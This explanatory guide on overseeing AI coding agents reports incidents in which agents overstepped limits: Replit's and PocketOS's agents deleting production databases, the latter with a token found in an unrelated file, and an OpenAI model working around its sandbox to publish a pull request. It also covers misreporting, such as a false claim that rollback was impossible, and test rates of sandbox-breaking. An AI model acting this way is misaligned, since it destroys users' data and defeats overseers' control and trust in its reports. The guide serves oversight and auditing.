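The technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had frozen the project to prevent changes to live systems, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

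When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked after database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. It may have taken the empty results for a fault it had to fix, but the only evidence for this is its own explanation.

The freeze didn't block the command, and nothing separated the agent's workspace from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this should "never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically. It also worked on its rollback system, which restores an earlier state, and started building a mode in which the agent only plans.

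Lemkin seems to have learned of the deletion from the agent itself. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback would not work, but that the rollback did work. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

Checking the documentation would have given him reason to doubt the agent. The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's description of the feature, which says that a rollback includes database changes. The passage refers to the development environment, so it didn't guarantee that a rollback would restore production data, but one was clearly worth trying.

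Masad confirmed that the agent deleted data, but some smaller points remain unclear. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while in his own post he credits the rollback. The agent may have invented its answer about recovery, or it may have lacked information about the options. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported deleting the database, because "it was wrong". Given Masad's statement, Lemkin may have meant that the data wasn't permanently lost.

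### PocketOS, April 2026

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Both PocketOS and Railway, which hosted the database, confirm that an agent deleted it.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The volume held production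 data, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds.

The case seems to combine both problems. The agent was overeager when it searched for a token and deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. Choosing a production volume may have been an honest mistake, since the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

Several checks were missing. The token could do far more than manage domains, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation, whereas its dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. Cursor and the project had both given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but nothing enforced them. Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing". He doesn't explain what first alerted him to the deletion, but he had contacted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes.

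Railway disputes parts of Crane's account. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, leaving only a three-month-old backup. Abdelwahab says the backups just looked unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere.

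Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. But globalcommunityweekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* reports Crane saying that significant gaps remained. Crane published his post before Railway had recovered the database, so this statement may have been out of date. PocketOS and Railway also disagree about blame. Railway's chief executive described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully authorized token, while Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway.

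Railway handled the deletion like any other command with a valid token, so its records wouldn't necessarily distinguish the agent from a developer or a script. If the team gives the agent its own login, an auditor can more easily pick out the agent's actions later.

### OpenAI, July 2026

The third case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI was testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then opened a public pull request.

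Here the agent had two explicit but conflicting instructions and followed the one in the project's documentation. That could easily happen in ordinary work, because many repositories tell contributors where to submit changes. Earlier models had also tried to make the pull request but gave up when the sandbox stopped them, so only a more persistent model exposed the weakness in the sandbox.

The other missing check was a monitor for the whole run. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the sequence of actions, pauses the session if something looks wrong and alerts the user.

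OpenAI doesn't explain how it noticed the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but that removed very little of what the model had made public. Other entrants had already seen the pull request, and six later record submissions cite it, including one made by another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Outsiders can look up the pull request and the later submissions that cite it, but only OpenAI can confirm what it told the model and how the model got past the sandbox. The public disagreement seems to be mostly about OpenAI's response. The newsletter thezvi criticizes OpenAI for seeming to accept that its models will try to get around their sandboxes. OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged all the misses low in severity. In one of them, the harm was low partly through luck, because the model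 issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and the command timed out before it ran.

### How often do agents overstep?

Three incidents can't show how common this behavior is. System cards, the reports AI companies publish about their tests of new models, provide some numbers from staged situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model PocketOS was using) failed 8.2 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent of the time.

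Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but its card for the later Mythos 5 says that model still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal workings and concluded that the model was aware it was overstepping when it took these actions. If that is right, at least some of them were not honest mistakes.

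More recent tests measured whether models use off-limits resources. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside it. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports figures from an Anthropic test called Siren, which also used weakened sandboxes and counted misuse of outside resources separately from attempts to reach them.

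| Model | Used off-limits credentials or files | Misuse in Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The range in the last three rows covers the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 together. The two columns presumably differ in their scenarios or in what they count as misuse, so models should be compared only within a column. Both columns show a large improvement in the newest models. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 and is more widely available.

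These rates don't predict what happens in everyday work. In the first test, most tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, which is rarely true of ordinary tasks. The models in Siren also ran without the released products' safeguards. Both facts suggest that the real rates are lower. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

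The tests also cover only some of the patterns in Anthropic's incident log. They measure destructive actions and the use of off-limits credentials, but a model could do well on both and still cancel the wrong job. In Siren, stating the rules of the environment explicitly reduced the models' attempts to go beyond it, which gives developers a reason to tell the agent what to do when a login fails.

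Even a low rate adds up. Suppose a team gives its agents 200 tasks a month and an agent oversteps in 0.5 percent of them. That is one case a month on average, and the chance of at least one in a given month is:

*1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 0.63*

### How reliable is the agent's own report?

Crane presents the PocketOS agent's "confession" as proof of which rules it broke. The agent wrote that it hadn't read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, and a reviewer could easily check the action log to see whether it had opened those pages. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The log can't confirm that, because the model wrote the explanation afterward, when asked why it had deleted the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some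 came from the chatbot.

An agent's statements about recovery can do more damage than its explanations, because people act on them. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback, as Lemkin found by trying it. When data is missing, it is better to stop the agent first, since further repair attempts could overwrite what remains. The developer should then consult the provider's documentation or support staff before accepting that the data is gone.

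Agents sometimes report their own misconduct accurately, but the report is useful only if someone reads it in time. In another incident described by OpenAI, its long-running model worked around a security scanner that had blocked it and told the user it was doing so.

Newer models also seem to report their work more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6 percent dishonesty rate in code summaries from Anthropic's system card, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test probably used situations where an honest summary would be awkward, since few developers would tolerate an agent that misreported most of its ordinary work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that an audit of the final Mythos Preview found no undisclosed destructive actions, whereas Opus 4.6 and earlier versions of Mythos had several.

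A developer can therefore give a current agent's summary more weight than a 2025 agent's. But honesty only rules out deliberate omissions. An agent that mistook a colleague's query for its own and killed it could honestly report that it had "stopped an old test run".

### Auditing a session

Suppose the export session contains 74 tool calls, and the agent's summary is "Added the index on the test database, timed both exports and cleaned up." The developer doesn't need to study every call. Searches and file reads inside the project can be skipped unless a file contains secrets, and repeated test runs can be treated as one. For everything else, the developer lists the command, its destination, the credential it used and what it changed, then compares each entry with the request:

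| Command | Destination | Credential | What changed | Requested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the index | Test database | Test login | Orders table | Yes |
| Time both exports | Test database | Test login | Output files | Yes |
| End a running query | Test database | Test login | A colleague's report | No |
| Upload the timings | Public code-sharing site | Developer's GitHub login | New public page | No |
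| Delete three branches | Team's code server | Developer's GitHub login | Old export branches | No |

When comparing the agent's actions with the request, the developer can be as strict as auto mode's classifier. Under Anthropic's rules for the classifier, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question. Approval of one action also doesn't authorize a similar one later.

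If the agent passed part of the job to a helper agent, the developer should compare the helper's actions with the original request. If the main agent's instructions went beyond that request, the helper's actions may look authorized when compared only with those instructions.

Next, the developer checks the summary against the log. Each claim in the summary should have a matching log entry, so "timed both exports" requires two completed runs, one of them for the feed. Each important log entry should also appear in the summary. This summary omits the ended query and the public upload, and "cleaned up" understates the deletion of three branches from a shared server.

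A log of tool calls also has gaps. It may contain a single line for a script that changed a thousand rows, so the developer has to read the script or check the database's log. The session file may also be on the computer where the agent works, where a careless command could delete it. Records kept by the database or the code-hosting service are less exposed to such a command, but they contain only what reached that service.

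A quick look is probably enough if the agent worked in a sandbox without network access or useful credentials. For long sessions, a simple program can pull out deletions, connections to unfamiliar destinations and uses of credentials. A second model can go through the rest, as OpenAI's monitor does during a run, but it will also miss things, so the developer should personally check anything that touched a live system.

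When the audit turns up something unauthorized, the developer should first stop the session and save a copy of the log. What follows depends on the effect:

- **Credentials:** Revoke any token or password the agent used without permission or exposed, then check the service's records for other uses of it. Revoking comes before repairs, because a script the agent left running could undo them.
- **Deleted data or branches:** Restore them from a backup, the provider or a colleague's copy, and confirm the result directly instead of asking the agent.
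- **Stopped jobs:** Tell the owner, who may need to run the job again and may not know why it failed.
- **Public material:** Take it down, but assume that someone has already copied it, as the other contestants did with the pull request from OpenAI's model.

An audit is most useful soon after the session. Since the PocketOS deletion, Railway has kept deleted data for 48 hours before removing it permanently, including data deleted through its API. A team that relies on a weekly audit to notice deletions would find only about two in seven of them within 48 hours.

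## Keeping enough understanding of the codebase to judge the work

To audit the export session, the developer had to recognize that someone might still need the old export branches, and to review the code, they had to know that one customer's file comes from the feed. Developers often pick up such facts while looking for something else. For example, someone tracing a slow query opens a file with "feed" in its name, wonders what it does and remembers it six months later. If the agent does the tracing, the developer may never open that file.

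Developers learn a codebase largely by exploring it, so a developer who leaves the exploring to an agent learns less. Reviewing the agent's work requires that knowledge, so the more developers delegate, the worse they may become at judging the result. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, calls this loss of understanding "cognitive debt" and argues that it can build on itself, because reviewers who understand less let more design problems through, which makes the code harder to understand.

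Developers learn a codebase by exploring it, but also from colleagues, from writing code and from fixing what breaks. A new team member could explore for weeks without finding the feed. There is good evidence that people who hand over the work learn less from it, but less evidence that this makes them worse reviewers.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomized experiment from an Anthropic research program. They had 52 programmers complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which was new to all of them. Half could use a chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. They asked everyone to work as fast as they could, then gave them a quiz, without AI, on debugging,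 reading code and the ideas behind the library.

The AI group scored about 50 percent on average, and the group without AI scored about 65 percent. (Anthropic's summary gives 67 percent for the second group, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

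The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by fixing its own mistakes. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors involved Trio itself.

Scores also varied widely within the AI group, depending on how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average score | Average time |
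|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

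The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI and took only a few minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything. But the groups were small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been stronger programmers. Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns don't establish cause and effect.

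### Finishing a program without understanding it

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent instead of a chat assistant. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups had AI, so the study measures the effect of having AI write the code, not of using AI at all.

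The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time. But when the researchers asked each student 12 questions about their own code, the agent group scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. This happened even though the agent showed its changes as diffs and summarized its work.

Reviewing more carefully may have helped a little. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 62 percent for the six who sometimes let changes through by sending the next prompt. But the careful reviewers also tended to know more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

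Using the agent, students with weaker programming backgrounds built games as accurate as stronger students' games, but they understood their code less well. A team that judges developers only by their finished work could easily miss such a difference.

### Does weaker understanding lead to worse review?

Neither experiment measured whether people missed more of an AI's mistakes, and the closest results are mixed. The large gap in debugging scores suggests they might, because a reviewer has to find errors and work out what causes them. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, however, half the questions tested whether students remembered what was in their code, which a reviewer could look up. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on those about what would happen if a piece of code shown on the screen changed, which seem closest to what a reviewer does. Each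 student answered only about three of these, so the study could have missed a difference.

The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their game without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent group started with better code but understood it less, and the researchers' analysis suggests these effects cancelled out. The equal result is less reassuring for a reviewer, who can't assume that the code is good.

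Lack of attention may hinder review as much as lack of knowledge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or to handle approval requests and other interruptions, were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show which causes which.

### Do these results apply to experienced developers?

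The results probably apply to experienced developers working in unfamiliar code. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but according to the paper, more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though only four people had three years or less. All the participants were new to Trio, and a senior developer who opens the export code for the first time is in a similar position.

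The results are weaker evidence about code the developer already knows. Someone who wrote the export knows about the feed and can check the agent's findings against that knowledge. That developer's understanding is more likely to fade over months as agents change the code, and neither experiment ran long enough to measure this. Both also used small, invented tasks, so participants had less reason to learn than people who would have to maintain the code. However, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less involvement.

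In a survey of 21 engineers by Shukla and colleagues, 12 feared losing their understanding of the codebase. Only subtle bugs that get through review worried more of them (13). All but one of the engineers had at least eight years of programming experience. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51 percent said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. Park and colleagues found in Reddit discussions that keeping up with what agents had done took effort throughout the work, not just at review.

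These answers show that the concern is common, but they don't measure whether anyone has lost understanding. A developer who feels unsure about the code still has reason to take that seriously, because students' ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues. This may not hold for people working in large codebases.

### How agents can increase understanding

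Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 54.2 percent explored unfamiliar code or technologies with agents. They may well have understood more as a result, because without an agent developers often don't explore at all. A developer who would never have found time to read the export code can ask an agent how it works and learn something in 10 minutes. The experiments don't cover this situation, since all participants had to complete the task.

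*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI newly allows them to do. In it, 36.9 percent described work that had been beyond their reach, and some developers described learning new skills with AI. These are self-reports from one company, and someone can complete new kinds of work without understanding it well. Developers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) warned that using AI to integrate a new technology into a project can leave them with only a superficial understanding of it.

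Two people can produce the same code with AI even if one uses it to add to their practice and the other to replace it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, and checked which of them qualified for two international competitions that ban AI. The results are consistent with these competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and screening out those who use it as a substitute. The study is observational, and solving contest puzzles is very different from maintaining a company's code.

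### Practices that may preserve understanding

A developer doesn't need to know all 1,800 files. For the export, the developer should put the extra effort into learning which code sends orders to customers and what those customers depend on, because that matters most.

The developer can ask the agent for a guided walkthrough, such as tracing one order from the database to a customer's file, and open each code file along the way. The evidence for this is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked for explanations along with code, or asked follow-up questions about it, did well. But in Balepur and colleagues' table, the six students who asked the agent to explain their codebase had the lowest average, 64 percent. Those who pasted in the task's requirements averaged 65 percent, although the paper describes this group as the lowest. The nine students whose instructions referred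 to specific code did best, at 74 percent.

The students who asked for explanations may have done so because they were lost. A general explanation is easy to read without thinking, so it is probably better to ask specific questions, such as "What would break if two customers had the same file name?", and check the answers in the code. Anthropic points to modes designed for learning, such as Learning and Explanatory in Claude Code, but its experiment didn't test them.

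**Predicting the answer first.** Before reading the agent's account, the developer can write down where the export probably spends its time and which files are involved. If the developer expects delivery to be slow and the agent blames the database, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer knows what to check. Neither experiment tested this practice, but it takes only a few minutes, and people who did more of the thinking tended to learn more. Writing the guess down first also keeps the agent's answer from influencing it.

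**Writing difficult parts by hand** has the best support, because in both experiments people who had to work out more of the code themselves understood more. Typing alone doesn't seem to help. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out the AI's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

For the export, the developer could write the script that compares customers' files, which means finding out where each file comes from. This takes extra time, and it can be hard to resist asking the agent. In an early pilot of the experiment, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25 percent in a second pilot, despite an explicit warning. Those participants had less reason to learn than a developer who will maintain the code.

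**Following the agent as it works.** A developer watching the agent explore could notice that none of its searches included the word "feed" and suggest it. Watching may steer the agent more than it teaches the developer. Salerno and colleagues found that people learn what agents do from their output, changes, logs and displayed reasoning, but remain unsure what happens out of view. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, giving students summaries didn't close the gap in understanding either. Watching is probably most useful during the first searches, before the agent settles on an explanation.

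**Recording decisions.** After the work, the developer can write a few lines about why the team chose an index over a queue and why the feed must keep its row order. Choudhuri found that developers already write down knowledge they used to keep in their heads, so that AI can follow it. Shukla and colleagues' agent, Hedwig, stores architectural decisions and reuses them in later tasks, but the researchers didn't test whether this helps developers understand the code. The record can still help the next person. The developer should write it without the agent's help, because trouble explaining a decision is a sign that they may not understand it.

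### Showing how the agent's decisions unfolded

*Beyond the 'Diff'*, published in April 2026, proposes software that would make an agent's decisions easier to follow. The team first writes its design rules in a form that a program can check. The software records the agent's reasoning and tool calls, displays them as a graph that links each step to the next, and flags any step that conflicts with a rule.

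In the paper's example, an agent speeds up a product catalog. The team requires all database access to go through one module, but the agent queries the database directly because this is faster. The code passes its tests and the diff looks harmless, but the reviewer can see in the graph why the agent used a direct query and which rule the query broke.

The proposal also requires that the reviewer be able to reconstruct the agent's main steps. If the reviewer can't, the team should treat this as a sign that understanding is slipping, and intervene.

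The paper reports no tests with developers, only one invented scenario, and calls for studies of whether the approach reduces mental effort. Its claim that professional developers would gain context without more review work is a prediction, and the graph adds to what they have to read. The software could also miss a problem if the agent's stated reasoning is incomplete or if nobody has written the relevant rule. In the export case, it wouldn't have flagged the missing feed unless the team had already recorded that the feed was an export.

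A team doesn't need to build any of the software to try out the requirement that developers reconstruct the agent's steps. Before merging the export change, the developer could explain from memory what the agent found, why it chose the index, and why the feed needed a separate fix, then compare the explanation with the action log. If the explanation has gaps, the developer should go back to the code before merging.
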